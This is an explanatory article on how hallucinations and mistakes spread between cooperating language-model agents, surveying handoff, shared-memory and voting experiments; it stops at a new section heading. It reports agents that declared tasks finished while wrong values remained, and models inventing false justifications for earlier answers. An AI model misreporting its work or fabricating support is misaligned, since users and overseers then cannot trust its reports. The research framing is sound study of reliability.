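# How errors and hallucinations spread among language-model agents that share context and tools

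## How one agent's mistake becomes another agent's premise

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. An agent is such a model working in a loop. It reads a task, chooses an action such as a web search or a message, reads the result and chooses again. Two or more agents that work on the same task and exchange messages, files or memory form a multi-agent system. Companies use these systems for work such as research, programming and customer service. The usual argument for using several agents is that they can split up the work and check one another.

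Each agent in a team also reads what the others wrote, so it can treat another agent's mistake as fact. Researchers have measured this in different settings and found conflicting results, with some teams multiplying errors and others removing them.

### A team of three agents

Suppose a maker of air purifiers wants a report on the German market. A research agent collects facts, an analyst agent does the calculations, and a writer agent turns everything into prose. A fourth agent, the orchestrator, assigns their tasks and combines the results.

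To search the web, the research agent writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the text that comes back is added to what the model reads next. This is a tool call, and the tool can also be a calculator, a database or an email account. The model's context is all the text it reads before its next output: the instructions, messages from others, and its own earlier actions and their results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes an agent as a rule that maps this history to the next action, after which the system adds the action and its result to the history. A false line in the history stays in the input to every later decision unless someone edits it out. If the agent writes a correction, the context holds both the false line and the correction.

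A handoff occurs when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. A research agent may read forty web pages but give the analyst agent only a half-page summary. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps everything in one stream, whereas a team must compress its findings into messages and loses some information each time. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a study of message formats, describes multi-agent systems as relay systems in which planners, executors and reviewers re-encode the important information at every handoff.

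### Four ways for one number to travel

Suppose the research agent finds forecasts and press releases but no total for 2025. It writes anyway that Germans spent €420 million on air purifiers that year. No page it read contains that number. The correct total in this hypothetical case is €310 million.

Errors spread most obviously through direct messages. The analyst reads the €420 million, divides the client's sales of €63 million by it, and reports a market share of 15%. The division is correct, but the share should be about 20% because the €420 million is wrong. A search for the €420 million will not find this second false number. *PCM* (2026), which proposes messages that carry evidence of the tool calls behind them, makes the general point that a false claim accepted by one agent becomes a premise for every agent downstream.

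The figure can also spread through shared files or memory. The research agent has saved it in the team's notes, which are part of the shared context, the text that more than one agent reads. The writer then sees the €420 million in both the notes and the analyst's message, so two sources seem to agree, although both figures come from the same guess. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing teams of agents in simulated office work, lists this among its risks as "false corroboration from shared provenance". Files also remain after the task ends, so next year's report may start from the same number.

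Errors can also spread through tool results, which is less obvious because people tend to think of tools as keeping a model accurate. When the analyst enters €420 million into a forecasting tool, the tool works correctly and returns a table of sales up to 2030, in the same form as it would with good data. An error can also begin in the tool, for instance when a database returns the 2019 total under the heading 2025. A wrong result like this, in the normal form and with no error message, is a silent fault.

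Finally, agents copy one another's reasoning. The orchestrator might give a second analyst the first one's whole calculation to check. The second analyst may reject a number but keep the method that produced it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested a similar effect with the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four given numbers to make 24. Each solution has a tree structure, so the researchers could count how many changes separate one solution from another. Models that had read a wrong draft produced solutions closer in structure to that draft than models that started fresh did. This held even when the models were told plainly in the prompt that the draft was wrong.

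### Why the next reader cannot tell a fact from a guess

"The market was worth €420 million" reads the same whether the figure came from a statistics office or has no source. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) locates the problem in the handoff between agents. Just before the research agent wrote €420 million, €380 million might have been almost as likely a continuation, but the message records only the figure the agent chose. A near-tie and a confident choice can produce the same sentence, and the analyst can't tell from the text which one it was. The paper is mostly an argument rather than an experiment, but it does report that several models were less overconfident when they received a signal of the earlier uncertainty along with the answer.

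Naming a source gives the reader only limited assurance. If the research agent writes "according to the trade database", the reader has to trust that the agent called the database, that the database returned this number, and that the agent described the number correctly. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) treats these as separate claims. Any one of them can be false while the others are true.

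Even if the research agent had written "perhaps around €420 million", the "perhaps" might well have been lost as other agents restated the figure. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. Most of the models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. With the radiology sentences, a Claude 4.5 model had raised it in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five.

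Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news article through a chain of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructing the model each time to share the important parts with the next agent. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions tended to disappear. Few real teams chain 100 agents together, but most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Human readers in the same project rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals.

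Ma and colleagues simulated an office workflow in which agents turned a tentative remark into a false fact. A finance manager says in a meeting that they personally lean towards an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. Agents then summarise the meeting, update the customer database and write to the customer. Of 146 first summaries, 137 misstated how tentative the manager's support was, but only 3 misstated the status of the decision. In the database entries that followed, 43 of 150 had the decision wrong. It seems that the first agent drops the hedge, and that the next agent, which sees only the summary, records the manager's preference as a decision. Wrong information appeared in 96 cases, and later steps caught it in 60 of them before it reached the customer. Because the researchers designed the workflow to produce this failure, the rates are better evidence of how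 it happens than of how often it happens in practice.

Agents further down the chain often can't check what they receive. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) hypothesizes that meaning drifts along a chain because the later agents work without the original source. The writer in the example has only a summary of a summary and can't consult the forty web pages.

### Hallucination, the two kinds of error, and adoption

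A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its evidence. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish factuality errors, which contradict the facts used to judge the task, from faithfulness errors, which contradict the agent's own instructions, messages or tool results, or lack support in them. The research agent's figure of €420 million is both, since the real figure is €310 million and no page the agent read gives €420 million.

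Once the figure is passed on, a message can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. The analyst repeats the €420 million it received, so a checker that compares each message only with the previous one would miss the error. Conversely, if the writer ignored the analyst's 15% and wrote 20% for no reason, that would be a faithfulness error even though 20% happened to be correct.

An agent can see a false claim without adopting it. Adoption means that the agent asserts the claim or relies on it as a premise. Xie and colleagues count an output as adopting a claim if it logically implies the claim or if its conclusion would no longer hold without the claim. A writer who notes that "the research notes give €420 million, but no source supports this" has quoted the figure without adopting it. The analyst's 15% relies on the figure, so the analyst has adopted it even if the number 420 appears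 nowhere in the analyst's message. When most of the agents hold the same false claim and keep holding it, they have reached a false consensus. Xie and colleagues formally model how a claim leads to false consensus.

Agents can make the same mistake without getting it from one another. Three research agents working separately might all arrive at the wrong figure of €420 million because they run on the same model or read the same misleading article. These are correlated errors. In principle, researchers can test whether an error spread by removing the first agent's claim and running the second agent again. If the second agent still makes the mistake, it did not spread from the first. Studies that only count how many agents are wrong at the end cannot distinguish correlated errors from errors that spread.

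Coordination failures can happen without any false statement. Suppose the orchestrator widens the report from Germany to the whole European Union, and the change reaches the writer but not the analyst. Every number is then correct for Germany, but the report is useless because it is supposed to cover the EU. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, several customer-service agents gave compensation to the same customer. Each agent had its own approval limit, and the company capped the total. The payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, which could happen even when every agent stayed within its own limit. Better fact-checking would not have helped much, because the agents needed to check what the others had already paid.

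### Two calculations

Suppose the report takes five steps, each step comes out right 90% of the time, and each depends on the one before. The chance that all five are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. In general, *t* steps that each succeed with probability *p* all succeed with probability *p*ᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to some level *s*, and the answer is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 90% per step, success drops below one half at the seventh step. At 99% it takes until the 69th. So a modest improvement in each step buys a much longer chain, which is the cheerful way to read the same mathematics.

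Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no question separately, and the majority answer is taken. Each agent is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a particular pair is wrong while the third agent is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. There are three such pairs, which makes 0.027, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.001, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if the three agents always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra agents add cost without improving accuracy.

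Both results assume that errors are independent, and the chain also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes and that every step is necessary. Real systems break these assumptions, so the results can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Errors with a common cause make the vote less reliable but help the chain. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time and always fail together, the whole chain succeeds 90% of the time. A later agent may also catch a mistake, as happened with most of the false discounts, or the writer may leave the market total out of the report, so that the €420 million does no harm. On an open question, voters may give different wrong answers, so that no single wrong answer gets a majority.

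Failure rates can also be higher than the formulas predict. Retrying works best when the attempts are independent, and they usually aren't if the failed attempt is still in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed tool calls, cites an analysis by Yang of agents fixing real software bugs, in which treating the retries as independent overestimated the chance of at least one success in three tries by 17.4 percentage points. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that failures cluster at particular stages and that coding agents show measurable strain before they fail, neither of which fits a constant error rate.

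*LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis over many turns, gives some idea of how much early mistakes matter. Failures specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's wrong turns and up to 69% of other models'. The most common of these failures were cascade errors, where the current turn is fine in itself but builds on an earlier wrong result.

### One model and its own mistakes

All of this can happen with a single agent, because its context contains text it wrote itself, some of which is wrong.

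Early evidence comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step, such as whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered no, then falsely explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. Asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered correctly. Across three sets of 500 questions, the models began with yes or no more than 95% of the time and justified the answer afterwards. When shown their false justifications separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had the knowledge to avoid most of these errors, but made them to support an answer they had already given. Both models are long out of date, and even then, asking them to reason before answering removed many of the wrong answers.

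Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect over many turns. On each turn, a model had to look up a word in a list, find the number next to it, and add that number to a running total. The researchers altered the model's history so that a chosen share of its earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though each turn was scored only on whether the new addition was right, not on whether the previous total was. They call this self-conditioning. Very large models coped well with a long history of correct answers but still got worse when the history contained mistakes. Training models to write out their reasoning before they answer, known as "thinking", removed the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

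Reasoning does not entirely solve the problem. All the models that Cheng and colleagues tested were reasoning models, and wrong drafts still lowered most of the open models' scores on mathematics problems by about 10 to 20%. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 52% to 18% on hard questions from a 2024 mathematics contest after reading one wrong draft. The best models' scores barely changed on those questions (GPT-5 went from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%), but the questions may have been too easy for them to show the effect, and GPT-5 lost about six points on another contest. The two studies' results probably differ because Cheng and colleagues told the models to check the draft, so the models had to work through it, whereas Sinha and colleagues noticed that thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers. An agent at a handoff cannot ignore the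 earlier text either, because its job is to work from the message it receives.

In larger models too, one unsupported claim makes another more likely. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined long factual answers from open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a larger Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the factor was 1.71. But the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one was 74% in the small model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying each percentage by its model's factor gives the chance of an unsupported claim right after another, which is roughly 80% in the small model and 50% in the larger one. The larger model therefore makes fewer errors in both situations, but its errors are more clustered.

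Outside corrections can work very well. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B (thinking off) keep a simple count of records, and at one point secretly added 10 to the count in the model's history. The wrong count persisted in 20 of 20 runs. When every later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. But the reminder was always exact, and a real team seldom has anyone who can supply exact corrections.

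The most recent experiment is also the closest to a handoff between agents. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents in the middle of planning tasks, just after they had saved a wrong value, and had gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 continue from the history. The new agent got 66% of the remaining items right when given a note that identified the mistake and supplied the right value, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note of the same length. The researchers also rewrote the history so that the first agent appeared to have saved the right value, but left the wrong value in the saved plan. The new agent then got 44% right, compared with 50% when the history was unaltered and showed the mistake. Most runs reached their step limit, which may account for part of the gap.

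Such mismatches also arise without tampering. In 393 of 1,074 original runs that the agents had declared finished, the agent left a wrong value in place. In each of these 393 runs, the agent's own history contained a tool result confirming that the value had been set.

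## Passing work down a chain of agents: three experiments with different results

In a chain, each agent finishes its part of a job and hands the result to the next, as the research agent, analyst and writer did in the air-purifier example. Three experiments suggest that whether a longer chain is less reliable depends on how the chain works. It always would be if every handoff carried the same independent risk. In one experiment, false numbers became harder to catch as they moved along the chain. In another, a score for unsupported claims fell by about a third over three agents. In the third, a chain made more than a million moves in a puzzle without a mistake.

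### From a wrong number to an approved conclusion

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts exact figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose. Each later agent reads only what the previous agent wrote. The reviewer never sees the filings, so it can check only whether the report is internally consistent.

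The tasks came from FinanceBench, a set of expert-annotated questions about real company filings. Singh and Pawar used 140 questions whose answers contained numbers. As soon as the researcher agent finished, a program changed two or three numbers in its output, for a total of 346 false numbers. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

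The paper describes four states that a false number passes through: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. Suppose the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. At this stage the error is a raw fact, which anyone with the filing can check. The analyst then calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. This derived figure appears in no filing, so a checker would have to redo the calculation. The writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, which makes the error part of a narrative. Singh and Pawar call the error invisible once the reviewer has approved the report as well reasoned.

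To measure how hard the errors were to catch, they ran two detectors on the output of every stage. The first, GPT-4o, had to flag suspicious claims without seeing the right answers. The second, a simple program, compared each number with the right answers, the supporting passages and the researcher agent's original text.

| Output examined | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the program | Caught by either |
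|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The biggest drop came when the analyst turned the raw numbers into calculations. The reviewer made little difference, probably because it edits the text without transforming it. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 false numbers (23.7%) were caught by neither detector.

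Some of those 82 may have done no harm, because a false number also goes undetected if the writer leaves it out. In a later experiment in the same paper, with a different model and no checks, the false numbers were still present in 96.8% of cases after the researcher, 92.2% after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% after the reviewer. So detection probably fell partly because numbers dropped out of the text. But this count seems to cover only the false number itself, so it would miss a false growth rate that the analyst had calculated from it.

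A better model helps with detection, at least at the start of the chain. When Singh and Pawar gave the researcher agent's output to four other models, the share of false numbers caught ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for the largest Qwen3.5 model. All four caught percentages more often than dollar amounts. A percentage that is off by ten points often looks absurd, but $71.2 billion is a believable cost for Boeing, and a model would need the filing to tell that it is wrong. Singh and Pawar also estimate that the Qwen model would catch only 60 to 65% at the end of the chain, but they projected this from GPT-4o's decline and did not measure it.

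### What the escape rates measure

Singh and Pawar then rebuilt the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and put a checking program at each of the three handoffs. Before the next agent read the numbers, the program compared them with reference values and attached a correction to any that were wrong. The first check caught 75.4% of the false numbers, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%, so the paper's escape rates are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%.

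The paper treats the chain as a Markov process, a model in which the chance of what happens next depends only on the present state. To predict how many errors get through all three checks, it multiplies the rates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

That is 10.6%, or about 37 of the 346 false numbers, but 56 (16.2%) were still in the final reports. Singh and Pawar put the difference down to rounding and format changes that the program failed to recognise.

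The multiplication has a more basic problem. It is valid only if the second rate is measured on errors that passed the first check, and the third on errors that passed the first two, but the published rates seem to be shares of all 346 errors. If the formula held, the three checks together would have caught 89.4% of the errors, but they caught 76.9%. The first check caught 261 and the three together caught 266, so the second and third found only five of the 85 errors that the first had missed. Nearly everything the second check caught was a number that the first had already flagged and the analyst had repeated anyway.

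Reporting each check's catches as a share of all 346 false numbers also makes the errors look harder to catch at the end than they were. Only 24.6% of the false numbers were still in the text by the third check, so even a perfect check could not have caught more than that. Dividing the number of errors each check caught by the number still in the text roughly corrects for this.

| Check | False numbers still present | Caught, out of all 346 | Caught, out of those present |
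|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | about 78% |
| After the analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | about 74% |
| After the writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | about 43% |

Detection still gets worse along the chain, and prose is harder to check than a list of figures. But the chance that the last check misses an error is closer to 57% than to 89%.

Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the check after the researcher, which they say is worth more than the other two combined. Catching an error before other agents build on it is sensible, but they never ran the chain with only that check. Even with it in place, 70.2% of the false numbers appeared in the analyst's output, and the big drop came after the second check. The second check may have caused much of the reduction by repeating corrections that the analyst had ignored.

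### Checking at the handoffs

The three checks together cut the share of false numbers that reached the final report from 60.7% to 16.2%, and raised the number of reports with no false numbers from 26 to 96 out of 140. A single check at the end of the chain left 58.4% of the false numbers in place. Singh and Pawar conclude from this that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

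The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because no agent came after the check at the end, so it could report errors but not correct them. The 2.3-point difference between checking at the end and not checking at all must therefore be chance. In a real company, a check at the end could block the report or send it back. It would also have errors to find, because in the first experiment the program that held the right numbers still caught 67.1% of the errors in the finished reports. This experiment does show that corrections help when a later agent can act on them.

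Reports also scored lower for internal consistency when the checks were at the handoffs. On a scale of 1 to 5, a model gave these reports an average of 3.93, compared with 4.44 for reports with a check at the end. Some of this difference may be noise, because reports with no checks averaged 4.16 even though their chain worked exactly like the one with a check at the end. But Singh and Pawar also found a plausible cause. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one, which left the report incomplete. The rating model wasn't given the true figures, so its scores couldn't take accuracy into account.

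The program flagged a correct number in only one of its 266 interventions, but it had reference values to compare against. A team that already had the right numbers would have little need for a research agent. Most companies could only give a checker rules, such as the largest discount that a contract allows.

Elina (2026) tested checks of this more realistic kind in *Maat*. Maat is commercial software that compares each handoff with a written contract and can stop the work if, say, an agent applies a 40% discount when the contract's limit is 10%. It uses no language model, so the same handoff always gets the same result. Elina ran 522 trials of six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage, with 6 to 15 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and faults planted in their data.

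The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six workflows. Elina later found that some of the scoring programs had given full marks whenever Maat stopped a run early for any reason. A manual review of all 94 stops found that 35 (37%) were false alarms. If stops without a verified fault count as failures, four of the six workflows did worse with checks than without them. Among runs that finished or stopped because of a real fault, the checks improved scores by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows and made almost no difference in the sixth. The false alarms came from mistakes in how the checks worked. Elina has since fixed these mistakes but has not yet tested the fixes in new runs.

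False alarms also add up along a chain, as other errors do. If five checks each wrongly stop 5% of sound work and err independently, together they would stop about 23% of it. So checking every handoff is only a good idea if the checks are very accurate.

### A chain in which unsupported claims declined

An experiment from June 2026 points in the opposite direction. Its researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, and scored all 1,250 answers. The questions covered ten topics, including the Roman Empire, photosynthesis, vaccines and black holes. Each later agent read the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. So unlike the analyst and the writer in the financial chain, it could go back to the original task. It could also draw on its own knowledge, which is much more useful for questions about photosynthesis than for questions about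 one company's costs.

The researchers split every answer into separate claims. They compared the claims with reference facts and had a language model judge whether each was correct, unsupported, fabricated, contradictory or out of keeping with its context. They used these judgments to calculate a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The score is a weighted estimate, so 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the claims were false.

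In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third. The researchers call the last score divided by the first the amplification factor, and a value below 1 means that the score fell along the chain. The factor was about 0.64 in the chains of three and 0.84 in the chains of two.

At the same time, factual accuracy, a separate measure of how well the answers agreed with the reference facts, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769. Answers can contain fewer hallucinations and still be less accurate if, for example, an agent removes or weakens claims that look doubtful, some of which are true.

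The researchers looked for this by matching the claims in each answer with those in the next. Later agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims, left 21.3% as false as before, and made 7.3% worse. They deleted or "overcorrected" another 15.2%, meaning they distorted or removed something true. Because the matching starts from claims in the earlier answer, it doesn't count false claims that the later agent invents. The rate at which later agents introduce errors could therefore be higher than 7.3%.

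The comparisons with other methods are also mixed. A single agent scored 0.417 for hallucination and 0.792 for accuracy. An agent that first retrieved documents scored 0.352 and 0.815, although another table in the same paper gives 0.333 and 0.798 for what looks like the same method. The chain had the lowest hallucination score but was the least accurate of the three, and the agent with retrieval was the most accurate.

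The design also included chains of five and seven agents and chains with errors planted at the start, but the published results give no figures for either. Those figures would show whether the improvement continues in longer chains and whether these agents catch the kind of planted error that passed through the financial chain.

### Was it the chain or the models?

The 500 chains used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score over the whole experiment was 0.4176, the same as the average for all first agents. Llama's was 0.2724, the same as the average for all third agents. This means that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek second and Llama third.

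So in the main runs, we can't separate the effect of being third from the effect of being Llama. The later agents may have cleaned up the earlier answers, or Llama may write answers that get lower scores. The comparison with a single agent has the same problem. The single agent's scores of 0.417 and 0.792 match the averages for the first position, so it seems to be GPT-5.3 working alone. The researchers don't report scores for Llama alone, which would be the most useful comparison.

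They did run the three models in all six orders, though, which helps a lot. The final scores depended mostly on which model went last.

| Last model | Hallucination score in its two orders | Factual accuracy in its two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

All of these answers come from the third position, so the differences between the rows come from the models. Replacing Llama with GPT-5.3 at the end raises the hallucination score from about 0.27 to 0.33. But GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it went first, so it does better at the end of a chain than at the start. Going from GPT-5.3 in first place to Llama in third lowers the score by about 0.15, and the drop is slightly more than half as large when GPT-5.3 is in both places. The chain does seem to help, but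 the improvement is only about half the size of the one in the headline figures.

GPT-5.3's accuracy was practically the same when it was first in the chain (0.792) as when it was last (0.790 on average). The drop in accuracy in the main runs is therefore probably due to ending with Llama, and there may be no real trade-off between removing hallucinations and keeping facts.

This estimate is still rough because it compares answers from two different sets of runs, and the paper reports only the final scores for each order, not the number of runs. GPT-5.3 might also write shorter or more cautious answers when given two earlier ones, which could lower the score without making the answer more useful.

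*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) avoids the problem through its design. The researchers gave chains of three agents the cases of 32 Taiwanese politicians who faced recall votes in 2025, and asked each agent to rate its support for the recall from −1 to +1. Every agent read the same official evidence. The first agent also read ten real social media comments, most of which favoured recall, and passed its position and reasons to the next. The researchers ran GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six orders, and also ran single-model chains. They compared each chain with an identical one in which no agent saw the comments, so each model's own leanings cancel out.

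The comments moved the first agent by 0.171 towards recall. The shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, a drop of 54% over two handoffs. The order of the models made no detectable difference, and the shift also shrank in chains where all three agents were the same model. This is better evidence that a chain can weaken a bad influence than the 500 chains provided, although nearly half of the influence remained at the third agent.

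It also suggests why. When an agent received a position that differed from what it would have concluded from the evidence alone, it changed the position 42% of the time, and on average it moved about a quarter of the way back to its own view. The agents could do this only because they had the evidence, which the analyst in the financial chain did not.

The first agent had more influence when it passed on its reasons. Later agents shifted by an average of 0.097 when they received its position, confidence and reasons, compared with 0.021 when they received only its position and confidence. Leaving out the reasons might protect a team from a misled agent, although it would presumably also make good findings less persuasive. Hsu and colleagues measured influence rather than error, because the agents were passing on political opinions with no agreed right answer. False facts might spread differently.

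### A million moves without a mistake

Some errors got through in both the financial chain and the recall chains. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) aimed for a chain in which none did. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that leading models usually failed beyond five or six discs when they had to write out the whole solution.

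Meyerson and colleagues assigned each move to a separate agent. Each agent received the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the discs. It had to return the next move and the new position, which went to the next agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning. Because no agent saw the history, old mistakes could not build up in its context. But if one agent had returned a wrong position, the next could not have detected the error.

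To prevent this, the system asked for each move several times, counted the answers as votes, and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (the small pieces in which a model writes text) or in the wrong format, and asked again. The run finished with every move correct.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose a vote is right with probability *p*, and make the worst assumption about the rest, which is that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Say the right answer wins after *n* wrong votes. It must then have *n* + *k* right votes, and any particular sequence of such votes has the probability

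*p*ⁿ⁺ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the other way round. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is

*p*ⁿ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵏ.

The first probability is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times the second for any *n*. Since every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such mirror image, the odds that the right answer wins the vote are also (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ to 1.

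If each vote is right 99% of the time, those odds are 99ᵏ to 1. With a lead of three, they are 970,299 to 1. Over 1,048,575 moves, that means about 1.08 expected wrong decisions and only a 34% chance of making none. Requiring a lead of four multiplies the odds by 99, to about 96 million to 1, and raises the chance of a perfect run to 98.9%. A lead of three was enough for GPT-4.1 mini because it was right more than 99% of the time on this task.

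For a task with *s* steps, the expected number of wrong decisions is roughly *s* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. To keep this below some small number *d*, the lead has to be at least

*k* ≥ ln(*s*/*d*) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The required lead, *k*, grows very slowly with the number of steps because it depends only on the logarithm of that number. In the example with *p* = 0.99, making a task a thousand times as long adds ln(1000)/ln(99), or about 1.5, to the required lead. A lead of six would be enough for a billion moves. The total number of model calls still grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the number of votes per step barely increases. Without voting, the chance of making a million correct moves in a row at 99% accuracy each is practically zero.

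The formula also shows why the steps have to be small. Votes count together only if they match exactly. An agent that had to make 100 moves would get them all right only 37% of the time, and the wrong answers would differ from one another. The system would need many more attempts to find answers that agree. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

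All of this depends on *p* being above one half. If the right answer has a 40% chance on some step and one wrong answer has the other 60%, more voting makes the result worse, because a lead of three picks the right answer 23% of the time and a lead of six only 8%.

### When the voters share a mistake

The derivation also assumes that the votes are independent, even though they all came from the same model reading nearly the same prompt. Meyerson and colleagues tested this before the full run by asking GPT-4.1 mini for the same 10,000 moves twice. It never got the same move wrong twice, which suggested that its mistakes were mostly random.

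In the full run, when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict. Short answers had an error rate of around 1 in 1,000, but answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the reasoning had become confused early on and was going round in circles. Discarding these long answers hardly changed the overall error rate because there were so few, but it reduced shared mistakes, which matter much more in a voting system.

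Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, and on this move some of the agents read one list from the wrong end, so they mistook disc 14 for the top disc on a peg when the top disc was disc 2. Two of the wrong answers printed in the paper gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so they counted as separate answers. The right answer won, but it was lucky that agents that made the same mistake didn't all vote the same way.

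In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this luck does not hold. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of pieces face each other on a single row and have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. They gave the models the winning strategy and used the same kind of voting, with one call per move and a lead of three. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, which takes only 195 moves. GPT-5.2 never solved it with 15 pieces on each side but solved it in 96% of runs with 16, which takes more moves, so length can't be the main problem.

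The problem was a few hard moves that a model got wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, so adding votes only reinforced the mistake. The model typically chose the right move but added or dropped a piece when writing out a long row of identical ones. Different models tended to fail on different moves, so a mixed group of voters might do better, although Pushkin and Abbé did not test one.

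Pushkin and Abbé's own solution gives the agents back some context. When the votes on a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes on what these plans imply for the next move. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%, but used almost five times as many tokens as simple voting. The method plans ahead only when votes disagree, and on the longest puzzles the votes were so often unanimous and wrong that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 per move to find a dissenting one.

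The million-move result depends on having a procedure to follow, as well as on independent errors. Meyerson and colleagues put the procedure in every prompt, and they acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle. They tested whether agents can carry out a known plan reliably, and they leave open whether agents can come up with the plan. In a small follow-up on multiplication, agents also voted on how to break the problem up. They got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers. This is promising, but every voter can write the right product in the same way, while two writers who summarise the same financial analysis will almost never produce the same sentence.

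Voting also can't repair a false input. In the puzzle, each agent starts from a correct position because the previous vote was correct. In the financial chain, the false number is already in the text when the analyst starts work. If Singh and Pawar had asked a hundred analysts to vote on the growth rate, every analyst who calculated it correctly would have reached the same wrong answer.

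## One false claim planted in six agent frameworks

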